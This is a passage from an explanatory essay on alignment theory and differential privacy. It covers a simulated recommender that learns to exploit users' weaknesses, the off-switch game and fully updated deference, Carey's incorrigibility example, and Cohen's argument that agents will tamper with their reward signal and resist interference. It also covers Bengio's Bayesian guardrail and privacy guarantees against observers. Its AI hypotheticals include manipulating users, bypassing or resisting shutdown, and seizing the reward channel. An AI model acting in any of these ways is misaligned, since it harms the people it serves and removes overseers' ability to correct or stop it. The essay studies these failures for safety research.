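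At first, the recommender given only the user's preferences did the least harm, and the one given only the user's weaknesses did the most. Both gradually learned the missing information from data on which videos the user finished. All the recommenders that had full viewings as their objective, including the one given no information at the start, moved towards the fully informed one's result, a loss to the user of about 2.4 per video. The aligned recommender produced a gain of about 3.

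The simulation therefore supports the claim only for a limited time. It also shows that the recommender's goal matters more than its knowledge, since the aligned recommender and the most successful manipulator had the same knowledge. The simulation leaves out some dangers of knowing people's values, because its recommender can only offer videos. Knowing what people care about most would be very useful to an AI that could make threats.

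To predict or steer someone, an AI needs only their policy, meaning what they will do if they see a particular video, hear a particular argument or receive a particular threat. The outcome therefore doesn't depend on separating wants from biases, which the simulation made easy by labelling them in advance. Every compatible pair of wants and biases gives the same policy, so an AI with a completely wrong idea of what people want could be just as good at manipulating them. Behaviour reveals the policy, at least in situations like those the AI has observed, and an AI that can vary what it shows people can keep extending that range.

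Armstrong and Mindermann's limit applies however capable an AI is, because no amount of intelligence can deduce values from a policy without further assumptions. The limit makes alignment harder, but it does not make manipulation harder. Designers also cannot keep an AI ignorant of human biases just by leaving them out of its data if it later interacts with people.

Something similar happens without deliberate manipulation. Gorman and Armstrong describe a field experiment on recommendations in which users clicked more because they couldn't find what they were looking for. A system that treated those clicks as evidence of preference would learn to make searching harder.

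### How much communication does agreement take?

Even if people can say what they value, conveying it to an AI may take a long time. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies N agents, some human and some AI, who exchange messages about M objectives, such as honesty and privacy. They must reach nearly the same estimate of how well each objective is met, to within a tolerance ε. Nayebi proves that in the worst case they need at least on the order of

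M × N² × log(1/ε) bits,

even if they are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power.

This information-theoretic limit sets a minimum on how much the agents must communicate, but the paper also proves that they can always reach agreement with a finite number of messages. With 1,000 objectives, one person, one AI and a tolerance of 1%, the formula gives about 27,000 bits, or some 3 kilobytes, ignoring a constant factor. Nothing here is underdetermined in the way that Armstrong and Mindermann's reward function is.

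The number of bits needed becomes impossibly large only if the number of objectives is enormous. Nayebi's extreme case has a separate objective for every possible state of the world. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe the world, that means 2¹⁰⁰ objectives and about 10³¹ bits. In a blog post about the work, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi concludes that aligning an AI to "all human values" is intractable, and recommends a small set of values instead. The conclusion that it is intractable follows only if human values are so irregular that each situation needs its own objective. If a few principles cover most situations, the number of objectives could be modest.

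Nayebi calculates an upper bound on the number of steps one procedure needs for agents with limited computing power to reach agreement. The bound is far greater than the number of atoms in the universe, but it doesn't show that agreement requires that many steps. A separate lower bound shows that agents who learn by random sampling may need an exponential number of samples to notice a rare but important state. A designer who already knows which state is dangerous can test it directly.

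The model also assumes that the objectives IRL is meant to infer are already known. Each objective is a fixed function that the agents can evaluate, and they disagree because they have different priors and different information about the world. The bound measures the resources needed to reach agreement about these objectives, not whether they are what people want.

### Is it impossible to specify harm completely?

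*What is Harm?* (Young, 2025) claims to prove that no specification can capture harm completely. Let O be the truth about what is harmful and I the specification. H(O) is the uncertainty about O before reading the specification, and I(O; I) is how much the specification reduces that uncertainty. The theorem states that I(O; I) is always less than H(O) if harm is "external" to the specification.

By the definition of information,

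H(O) − I(O; I) = H(O given I).

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about harm that remains after reading the specification. The gap is therefore positive exactly when some uncertainty remains, so a proof has to show that some always does. Young argues that harm is external and "contains information not present in" the specification. But this restates the claim that uncertainty remains, so the proof assumes its conclusion.

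If "external" just means that harm exists outside the document, the theorem is false. Suppose someone flips a fair coin in another room and writes down the result. The coin is external to the note, but anyone who reads the note knows how the coin landed. H(O) and I(O; I) are both 1 bit, so the gap between them is zero.

*On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025), a later summary, bases the result on three conditions: harm is uncertain, it is external, and the data-processing inequality applies. The coin meets all three and still leaves no gap. The inequality shows only that a specification cannot contain more information about harm than the evidence its writers had. If that evidence settles the question, the specification can settle it too.

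Young also suggests measuring the gap. In a made-up example with 1,000 medical cases, people's labels have an entropy of 0.8 bits and the system captures 0.4 bits of it. A real measurement like this would show that the system tested was incomplete, but not that a better one was impossible.

The conclusion could still be true, since people disagree about harm and new technology creates cases that nobody has considered. But proving it would require two different accounts of harm that both fit everything the specification's authors could ever learn, including what people say after long reflection. Armstrong and Mindermann meet that standard for behaviour, because the person who always picks cake would act the same whether they most wanted cake or most wanted to avoid it.

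## Does uncertainty that cannot be removed make an AI more cautious?

Some researchers propose building AIs that are unsure what people want, so that they ask before acting and let people switch them off. Behaviour alone can't establish what people want, so this uncertainty may be permanent. But an AI has something to gain by asking only if the answer could reduce its uncertainty.

### The off-switch game

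The argument comes from a simple game in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A robot is considering an action worth U to a human, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, bypassing its off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims only to get the best result for the human.

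Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

| Robot's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a human who knows U | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

A well-informed human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting yields the larger of U and 0, which is never worse than acting or switching off. If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better on average.

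The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot grows more confident. If the chance of −20 is only 1%, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9. A small rate of human error can then reverse the result. If the human chooses wrongly 5% of the time, waiting is worth 5.3 in the original example and is still the best option. In the 1% case, waiting is worth about 9.4, so the robot does better by bypassing the human. People would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

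### Uncertainty that no answer can reduce

Now suppose the human knows no more about U than the robot does, and approves the action half the time whatever its value. Waiting is worth

½ × (−2) + ½ × 0 = −1,

which is worse than dropping the action. If the chance of +10 were 0.8 instead of 0.6, acting would be worth 4 and waiting only 2, so the robot would act without asking. When the human's decision has nothing to do with U, the value of waiting always lies between the values of acting and dropping the action. It can't exceed the better of the two.

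Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula that separates the two influences. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

gain from waiting = σ² × r − |μ| × c.

Here r is the average rate at which the chance of approval rises with U, and c is the chance that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The robot's uncertainty, σ², is always multiplied by r. If the human's choice doesn't depend on U, r is zero, and no amount of uncertainty makes waiting worthwhile.

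A robot that maximises expected value can average over any uncertainty it will never reduce. If it gives U a 60% chance of being +10 and a 40% chance of being −20, and can never learn which is true, it makes the same choice as a robot that is certain U is −2. Underdetermination therefore gives it no reason to defer. Designers could make the robot less certain than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes it less useful to the human, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

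### Fully updated deference

Even when people have useful information, the robot may not need to obey them to get it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the human's decision is the only source of information about U. If there were other sources, the robot might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed this into an objection called fully updated deference. A robot that could discover U by studying people would also get 6 in the example. If it could then find another plan worth 3 whenever the first one turned out badly, it would get 6 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2, while a robot that people had switched off would get nothing in those cases. Once a robot has learned all it can from people, it gains nothing by asking them. A robot that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown while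 it is still learning.

This would do little harm if the robot ended up with the right idea of what people want. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that is convinced people want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. When people try to shut it down, it asks for their favourite colour, kills them and makes paperclips in that colour. The AI's uncertainty doesn't protect people, even though they can resolve it.

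In a reply included in the post, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, says that such an AI would need a prior that gave every goal except paperclips a probability of zero. With a broader prior, it would ask permission unless it was already certain what the human would decide. He adds that small errors would be tolerable, since an AI that achieved 99.9% of what people could have would probably still do far better than people on their own. Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops investigating when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He also expects any learning rule people currently know how to write down to lead to an estimate far from human values. According to the post, the disagreement depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

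A broader prior does not guarantee that an AI will learn people's true values. Evidence is sure to lead it to those values only if they are identifiable, and the planner–reward theorem shows that behaviour alone does not identify them. If the AI's prior favours a harmful alternative that predicts the same behaviour as the true values, the AI will keep favouring that alternative however much behaviour it observes. People's protests won't change this, because both hypotheses predict them. Good assumptions about how people's behaviour relates to their values could fix the problem, but then safety depends on those assumptions and not on the AI's uncertainty.

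Russell's argument is stronger for an AI that still has much to learn, because people's answers could change its plans. But a more capable AI may learn faster, so this reason to defer depends on how capable the AI is.

### An error the AI doesn't know about

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming mistake can remove an AI's incentive to defer to a human even while the AI remains uncertain. In one game, the AI chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which it is and recommends an option. In 10% of cases, however, a sign error in the AI's reward function turns the −50 into +54. The faulty AI doesn't know whether the risky option will earn it a reward of 2 or 54, but both are more than 1, so it takes that option whatever the human recommends.

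The error leads to a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. Even if every other case earned the maximum of 2, the average would be −0.6. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty AI expects to gain more by continuing. The theorem about the off-switch game doesn't apply here, since it assumes the robot has the correct posterior.

If the programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown command, the human can recommend the safe option and then order a shutdown. This yields 1 when the AI works properly and 0 when it doesn't, or 0.9 on average. But a faulty AI may find a way to avoid the situation in which the command applies. Rewarding the AI for shutting down creates other problems. If the reward is too large, the AI shuts down even when it is working properly. If the reward only matches what it would have received by continuing, it will avoid the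 button whenever doing so brings even a small benefit. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that the AI has no incentive to remove, even if the rest of the system contains serious errors.

### When the AI knows things the human doesn't

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their main example, a human wants to delete some files, and an AI has obtained code for doing so. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

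| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human should refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and approve on version 2.0, where it is +2, for an expected value of 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the human still approves only on version 2.0, and the expected value rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The AI therefore sometimes acts without asking, even though the human is perfectly rational and shares its interests.

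Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, it can make the decision alone without losing any expected value. An AI that knows everything relevant its overseer knows therefore never needs to defer. When each side knows something relevant that the other doesn't, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always waits if the human knows only the first digit of the version number. If the human knows the full number, the AI acts alone on one type of code, and the expected value rises from 1 to 1⅓. In some other games, giving the AI less information also makes it defer less.

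The AI regains the incentive to defer if it can tell the human everything relevant that it has observed. If it says which type of code it has, the human can approve exactly the two good combinations, for an expected value of 2. Garber and colleagues show that a channel too narrow to carry all the relevant information can make the AI defer less than it would with no channel. Their results also assume that the game has a single round, that asking has no downside, and that both sides want the same outcome. Under those assumptions, bypassing the human is good for the human, but it becomes dangerous when the AI has misunderstood the goal.

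### Can people make their actions more informative?

The most recent defence of assistance games, in which an AI helps a person whose goal it doesn't initially know, concerns how the AI interprets people's actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a robot and a human building one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, shape A requires the next block to go at the side, while shape B allows it at the side or on top. The human wants A and places a block at the side.

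A robot that assumes the human is simply building gives this move probability 1 if the goal is A and ½ if it is B. If the robot initially gave A probability b, its posterior is 2b/(1 + b). A robot that starts with A at 20% raises it to only 33%, so it still builds B, and no move by the human can change that. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling.

If the robot assumes that the human chooses moves partly to inform it, one block is enough to show which goal the human has. Someone who wanted B would have put the block on top to avoid confusion, so a block at the side must mean the human wants A. For a certain class of games, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this strategy resolves the robot's uncertainty in a single step and is the best one for the pair.

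The move was ambiguous only because of the robot's assumption about how people choose moves. A human who wanted B and put a block at the side without thinking would mislead the robot. Critics have raised this weakness before, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot still responds more to people's actions, which gives them more control over the result. That works if the true goal is on the robot's list and people can signal it, but it doesn't help the robot distinguish between values that would lead people to send the same signals.

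### Is the reward the world or the signal?

An AI can also be uncertain about what its rewards depend on. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to an AI as its reward. The AI has to learn which actions raise the reward. It could hypothesize that the reward depends on the state of the world, or that it depends on the number that reaches the AI. Both hypotheses predict the same data as long as the box and camera work.

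*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an advanced agent can't rule out the hypothesis that its reward depends only on the signal it receives, because every reward arrives as a signal. The agent could test this hypothesis by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera that reads its reward. If the reward goes up, the agent has learned that controlling the signal is enough. It would then have a reason to prevent people from interfering, so that it keeps receiving the maximum reward.

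Uncertainty can give the AI a reason to experiment in this case. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.7 a day, tampering would earn 1 if the signal hypothesis is true, and the AI gives that hypothesis a probability of only 1%. A one-day test loses at most 0.7. If the AI cares about the next 10,000 days, the expected benefit is about 0.01 × 0.3 × 10,000 = 30. If it cares about only ten days, the benefit is about 0.03 and the test isn't worthwhile. This is why Cohen and colleagues discuss myopia, or caring only about the near future, as a possible remedy.

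Their argument has six premises, which Cohen sets out again in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at generating hypotheses about its environment.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.
3. It has no strong bias against the signal hypothesis.
4. It can test the hypothesis cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
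6. A sufficiently advanced agent can outwit less capable opponents, including people who try to stop it.

Several of these premises fail for some designs. The third might fail for an AI that has only ever played chess, which might find it much simpler to suppose that the world is a chessboard than that it is a planet containing a computer that simulates one. Cohen accepts this exception but expects advanced agents with real work to do to model the real world. The second could fail for a pessimistic agent, which plans for bad possibilities and so might refuse to run the test. Physically isolating the AI and its operator could make the fifth false. Cohen's deliberately optimistic estimate is a 10% chance that every dangerously advanced agent built without the argument in mind would violate at least one premise.

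Some researchers object to the first premise, arguing that training with rewards need not produce an agent that tries to get reward. People's brains learn partly from reward signals, yet most people don't devote their lives to stimulating those signals. Cohen replies that people also have innate drives, and that an agent that has to master unfamiliar games must work out what produces reward in each one. The second point is a good reason to expect that such an agent could consider the signal hypothesis. It is weaker evidence that the agent would pursue the signal in other situations, since an agent can understand where a reward comes from without wanting it.

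### Acting only when every plausible theory permits it

Permanent uncertainty can make an AI more cautious if its decision rule doesn't average over the possibilities. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a rule. It supposes that several theories of the world fit the data and that one of them is right, but nobody knows which. The rule can avoid underestimating the risk of an action by using the highest estimate that any of these theories gives.

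Suppose the action in the off-switch game is worth +10 with probability 0.95 and −20 with probability 0.05. Its expected value is 8.5, so an AI that maximises expected value takes it. A guardrail that blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of harm under some plausible theory would block this one if a theory under which the action is certain to cause harm has a posterior probability of 5% and counts as plausible. If no data can distinguish that theory from its rivals, the action stays blocked.

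Bengio and colleagues prove two main kinds of bound. The first applies when the data are independent samples from a fixed distribution and every theory predicts a different distribution. With enough data, the true theory becomes the most probable. From then on, the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and estimated harm will not underestimate the true risk, because a less probable theory can have the highest product only by predicting more harm than the true theory does. The proof doesn't establish how much data this takes, and the requirement that theories differ excludes cases where no amount of data could distinguish them.

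The second kind allows the data to depend on earlier events and different theories to make identical predictions. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is never discarded. As long as it is kept, the highest harm estimate among the remaining theories is at least as high as the true theory's estimate.

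The proof uses the fact that 1 divided by the true theory's posterior does not increase on average as data arrive. The chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is therefore at most δ, just as a gambler in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. This lower bound is more than α, and the combined posterior can't exceed 1, so the theory stays in the set. For example, if the true theory has a prior of 1% and the designers accept a 5% chance of failure, α must be below 0.0005.

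The same result can help with the ambiguity about rewards. Suppose a variable shows whether harm has occurred in one theory, and whether someone has recorded harm in another. While the records are accurate, the two theories predict the same data, so the data never change the odds between them. With a small enough α, the guardrail very probably keeps both. If the true theory treats tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

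The bounds assume that the true theory belongs to a countable set and has a prior probability above zero. They also assume that someone has specified harm well enough for the correct interpretation to be among the theories. They don't limit how many harmless actions the guardrail blocks. If the plausible theories included a reward function and its exact opposite, almost any useful action could look harmful under one of them.

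Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers, which exploded if a payout was too high. The AI began by treating 1,024 possible settings of the hidden values that determined the payouts as equally likely. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened, and explosions were frequent.

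In this small example, a computer can calculate the posterior exactly, but for the real world a neural network would have to estimate it. An agent proposing actions might then learn to find ones whose harm the network underestimates. The bounds hold no matter how capable the agent is, but only if the guardrail uses the exact posterior.

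## What does differential privacy promise against an observer of any ability?

Someone who holds sensitive data can limit what others infer from it by adding randomness before releasing anything. Differential privacy measures how strong that limit is. Its guarantee holds against an observer with unlimited computing power and any amount of side information, but it limits only how much one person's record can change the observer's conclusions. The observer may still learn a great deal about that person from everyone else's records.

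### A survey with deniable answers

In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed a method, now called randomised response, for surveying people about embarrassing or illegal behaviour. In one version, each person privately flips a coin. On heads they answer truthfully. On tails they flip again, and say yes for heads and no for tails. They give their true answer 75% of the time, so someone whose true answer is yes is three times as likely to say yes as someone whose true answer is no.

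By Bayes' rule, hearing a yes multiplies the odds by 3. An observer who started at 50% moves to 75%, and one who started at 1% moves to about 2.9%. More intelligence doesn't help, because the answer contains no further evidence about the coin flips.

The survey can still estimate how many people in the group have yes as their true answer. If 3,000 of 10,000 do, about 4,000 will say yes, made up of 75% of the 3,000 and 25% of the other 7,000. Researchers can work backwards from the total to estimate the 3,000, with a typical error of about 87 people.

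The privacy loss, written ε (epsilon), is the natural logarithm of the factor of 3, or about 1.1. To get any chosen ε, each person tells the truth with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), a general rule given in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2016), the journal version of the 2006 paper that introduced differential privacy.

### The definition

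Call two databases neighbours if they differ in one person's record. A randomised procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours x and y and every set S of possible outputs,

P[A(x) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(y) is in S] + δ.

In the pure version, δ is 0. The probabilities in the definition come only from the procedure's random choices. The guarantee does not depend on where the data came from, what the observer knows or how fast the observer can compute, so it is information-theoretic.

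The strength of the guarantee depends on ε. The table shows how much one output of a pure differentially private procedure could change the belief of an observer who knows every other record and wants to learn a yes-or-no fact about the remaining person.

| ε | Largest factor on the odds | Starting from 50% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1.1 (ln 3) | 3 | 75% | 2.9% |
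| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 55 | 98% | 36% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 97% |

The guarantee holds against any observer whether ε is 0.1 or 8, but at 8 it is very weak. ε sets an upper limit on what a procedure can reveal, and one that publishes many statistics may reveal much less than that about any single fact.

An organisation that people trust with their true answers can publish far more accurate totals for the same ε. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database with 523 women aged 52, one of whom is Jessie. Without her record the count would be 522, so publishing the exact count would reveal her age and sex to anyone who knew all the other records. The organisation can instead add Laplace noise to the count, with a probability that falls by a factor of e^ε for each step of 1 away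 from zero. Every published number is then at most e^ε times as likely with one count as with the other. When ε is ln 3, the typical error is about 1.3 people, compared with 87 in the survey of 10,000.

Three properties follow from the definition, and Dwork and colleagues prove each of them in a few lines.

The first is that further analysis of the output can't weaken the guarantee, for the same reason that the data-processing inequality holds.

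Privacy losses also add up across releases. If someone answers the same survey question ten times with fresh coin flips, ten yeses multiply the odds that the true answer is yes by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. The total loss is at most the sum of the individual losses, even if the observer chooses each question after seeing the previous answers, or if two hospitals with overlapping patients publish separately. Someone therefore has to set a total budget for ε and stop releasing data when it runs out.

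The guarantee weakens for groups. Each changed record can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^ε, so the privacy loss for k people is up to k times ε. For a family of five and an ε of ln 3, the factor can reach 3⁵, or 243. The same applies to a fact that appears in many of a language model's training documents. If the guarantee covers one document at a time with an ε of 2, the limit for a fact stated in 1,000 documents is a factor of e²⁰⁰⁰, which is too large to be useful in practice.

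A useful release cannot also protect large groups. If a database holds n people and ε is far below 1/n, even two databases with no record in common would produce nearly the same output, so the output would reveal almost nothing about the data.

### What the observer ends up believing

The definition limits the probabilities of outputs, but people care more about what an observer will conclude about them. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, connect the two. They give the observer an arbitrary prior b over whole databases, which can represent any side information. After seeing an output t, the observer's posterior for a database x is

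P(x given t) = P[A(x) = t] × b(x) / Σ P[A(z) = t] × b(z),

where the sum runs over every possible database z.

Now imagine that the organisation had replaced Alice's record with a fixed default before running the procedure, and that the observer knew this. Write x′ for the database x after the replacement. The observer's posterior would be

P′(x given t) = P[A(x′) = t] × b(x) / Σ P[A(z′) = t] × b(z).

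Since x and x′ are neighbours or identical, the numerators of the two posteriors differ by a factor of at most e^ε. Corresponding terms in the denominators' sums differ by at most the same factor, so the denominators do too. In the worst case one goes up and the other goes down, so the posteriors differ by a factor of at most e^(2ε).

Suppose ε is 0.1, and an insurer who saw the results of a study that left out Alice's record would estimate her chance of having lung disease at 10%. If the study had included her record and produced the same results, the insurer's estimate would be between 8.2% and 12.2%.

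Kasiviswanathan and Smith state their theorem twice, with different bounds on the total variation distance (TV) between the posteriors. The first statement gives e^ε − 1, while the restatement and proof give e^(2ε) − 1. The first bound is also correct. If two distributions differ by a factor of at most e^(2ε) on every event, their TV is at most (e^(2ε) − 1)/(e^(2ε) + 1), which is less than ε and therefore less than e^ε − 1. But the bound on the ratio of the posteriors, which matters more when the probabilities are small, is still e^(2ε).

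Kifer and colleagues reduce that limit to e^ε by replacing Jessie's record with one drawn from what the observer would believe about Jessie after seeing everyone else's records, rather than with a fixed default. Each output then has the same overall probability in both worlds, so the denominators are equal and only the numerators differ.

The promise covers every prior, even an absurd one, only when δ is 0. In an example that Kifer and colleagues adapt, all 100 people in a database are Hispanic, including Jessie. An observer wrongly believes that the other 99 are not, and gives Jessie a 1% chance of being Hispanic. The organisation adds bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the count of Hispanic people and publishes 101.3. The observer thinks the true count is 0 or 1. A result of 101.3 is very unlikely in either case, but it is about e¹⁰¹ times more likely if the count is 1,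 so the observer becomes practically certain that Jessie is Hispanic. If the organisation had replaced her record, the observer would have stayed at 1%. Laplace noise would have limited the factor to e^ε. Bell-curve noise needs a δ above 0, and its guarantee is that such jumps are rare when the observer's prior is accurate.

### Why the definition uses ratios

Kasiviswanathan and Smith show why total variation distance would fail as a basis for a definition, although it seems simpler and already limits how often an observer can guess right. Their counterexample is a procedure that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's name and complete record.

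Changing one person's record changes the output only when the procedure picks that person, so in a database of a million people the TV between neighbours is one in a million. Someone trying to guess a yes-or-no fact about Alice, starting from even odds, would succeed at most 50.00005% of the time. Yet the procedure exposes somebody completely every time it runs. Dwork and colleagues call this a "lottery" philosophy and reject it.

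A stricter limit on TV doesn't solve the problem. The limit would have to be below 1/n to exclude the lottery. But the TV between the outputs for any two databases of n people is at most n times the limit, so a limit far below 1/n would make the output nearly the same for every database, and therefore useless. A limit on the ratio excludes the lottery and still allows useful statistics. The lottery outputs "Alice, yes" with probability 1/n if her record is yes and 0 if it is no, so no finite ε permits it.

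The lottery does satisfy the definition if ε is 0 and δ is 1/n, where n is the number of people, so a δ that large gives no protection. Kasiviswanathan and Smith find that the guarantee is meaningful when δ is below about ε²/n. For a million people and an ε of 0.1, that is one in 100 million.

### What no useful release can promise

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed the stronger goal that access to a database should reveal nothing about a person that an observer couldn't have learned without it. Dwork and Naor (2010) prove in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that no useful release can guarantee this against every kind of side information.

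They use the radio presenter Terry Gross as an example. Suppose exact heights are secret, and an observer knows only that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. If a database publishes women's average heights by nationality, the observer can work out Gross's height, even if she isn't in the database.

The general proof turns the published information into the key of a one-time pad. Suppose a release will give its readers three bits they couldn't have predicted, 011, and a person's secret is 101. Someone who knows both gives the observer their XOR, 110. This side information is useless without the key, but an observer who reads the release gets the key and can recover the secret. For a noisy release, Dwork and Naor use error-correcting codes so that every sufficiently accurate version yields the same key. The proof needs some technical conditions, mainly that the useful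 information is hard enough to guess in advance.

Dwork and Naor concede that such an observer is arguably contrived. But the result shows that noise alone can't achieve Dalenius's goal, because the obstacle is the release's usefulness. Encryption avoids this problem by giving a key only to the intended reader, but with public statistics, the reader and the eavesdropper may be the same person.

In the usual example, a study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer who knows that Alice smokes raises her premium. The insurer would have done so whether or not Alice took part in the study. Kifer and colleagues point out that the first large study to establish the link ended in 1972, yet it supports the same inference about smokers born later.

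### When other people's records give someone away

In 2011 Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala argued that differential privacy may fail to hide a person's data when records are correlated. Suppose an observer knows that either all ten people in Bob's household caught a contagious disease or none did, and gives each possibility a 50% chance. The observer also knows about every other case in town. The town publishes its number of cases with Laplace noise and an ε of 0.5, and the published figure is exactly ten more than the number of cases outside the household. The odds that Bob's household caught the disease become e⁵, or about 148 to 1, so the observer is 99.3% sure that Bob had it.

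The town has still kept its promise. If it had replaced Bob's record with a healthy person's and published the same figure, the odds would have been e⁴·⁵, or 90 to 1, and the observer would have been 98.9% sure. Bob's own record made little difference because the other nine records were already enough for the observer to infer his condition.

One response is to protect the whole household. Dividing ε by ten, which requires ten times as much noise, gives ten people together the protection that the definition normally gives one. But this can't work for every correlation. To someone who doesn't know whether smoking causes cancer, all patients' records are correlated, because each one is evidence about the others. Hiding that correlation would hide the study's result.

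*Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) explains the disagreement over whether the guarantee assumes independent records by distinguishing between learning a value and changing it. Learning that Bob was ill also tells the observer about the rest of his household, and can change the probability of a published figure by a factor of 148. Changing only Bob's entry in the database changes that probability by a factor of at most e⁰·⁵, or 1.65. The guarantee therefore requires independent records only if it is meant to limit the effect of learning Bob's record, rather than the effect of changing his entry.

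This reply does not cover the causal version of Kifer and Machanavajjhala's argument. Suppose Bob joins a social network and introduces two friends, who then connect with each other. Deleting Bob's record leaves that connection in place, although it would not exist if he had never joined. The definition covers changes to an existing database, but Bob may care about the effects of having joined at all.

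### Does inferring something about a person violate their privacy?

Defenders of differential privacy say that an inference about a person does not violate their privacy if it would have been the same without their record. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021) replies to a study of the system that the US Census Bureau was preparing for its 2020 data. The study had found that differentially private data predicted voters' race from their names and addresses about as well as the older data did. Bun and colleagues thought this showed that the system was working. They write that to call the prediction a privacy violation "is to define science to be a privacy attack". The prediction changes when someone moves house or changes their name, so they regard it as a fact about names and places, not about the individual.

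The defenders' strongest argument is that an organisation can decide whether to use Alice's record, and differential privacy limits the consequences of that decision. The organisation can't prevent inferences that other people's records support, except by withholding what it has learned from them, and Dwork and Naor's theorem shows that no useful release rules out all such inferences. Groce (2014), in *New Notions and Mechanisms for Statistical Privacy*, adds that critics who say differential privacy assumes independent records are implicitly using Dalenius's idea of privacy. Groce rejects that idea but doesn't call the criticism objectively wrong.

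Critics can accept all of this and still say that the defenders compare the wrong things. Bob's employer now knows that he was ill, and it's little comfort to Bob that the employer would have known anyway. The employer learned this from data about nine people who live with Bob, rather than from a general fact about human beings, like the link between smoking and cancer. The definition doesn't distinguish between those two kinds of knowledge. Critics can also object that, although each person's decision to take part may make almost no difference, the organisation's decision to collect everyone's data exposes them all, and no individual can avoid this by opting out.

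*Congenial Differential Privacy under Mandated Disclosure* (2020) questions the Bayesian comparison. It is unclear what an observer should conclude about Alice's true record from a database containing a made-up one, since that depends on how the observer thinks the two are related. The paper favors comparing beliefs before and after the actual release. Kifer and colleagues reply that the change in belief can be arbitrarily large unless everyone agrees on the prior, and that this before-and-after comparison counts scientific discoveries as breaches. Machanavajjhala co-wrote that reply, so both researchers who raised the problem of correlated records now defend comparing beliefs with and without a person's record.

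Neither side disputes the theorems. The defenders' comparison seems right for an organisation deciding whether it may use someone's record, because it isolates the effect of using that record. But it is the wrong comparison for a developer who wants an AI not to know something, which is Dalenius's goal, because differential privacy doesn't prevent the AI from inferring it from the rest of its data.

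### Weaker promises in exchange for accuracy

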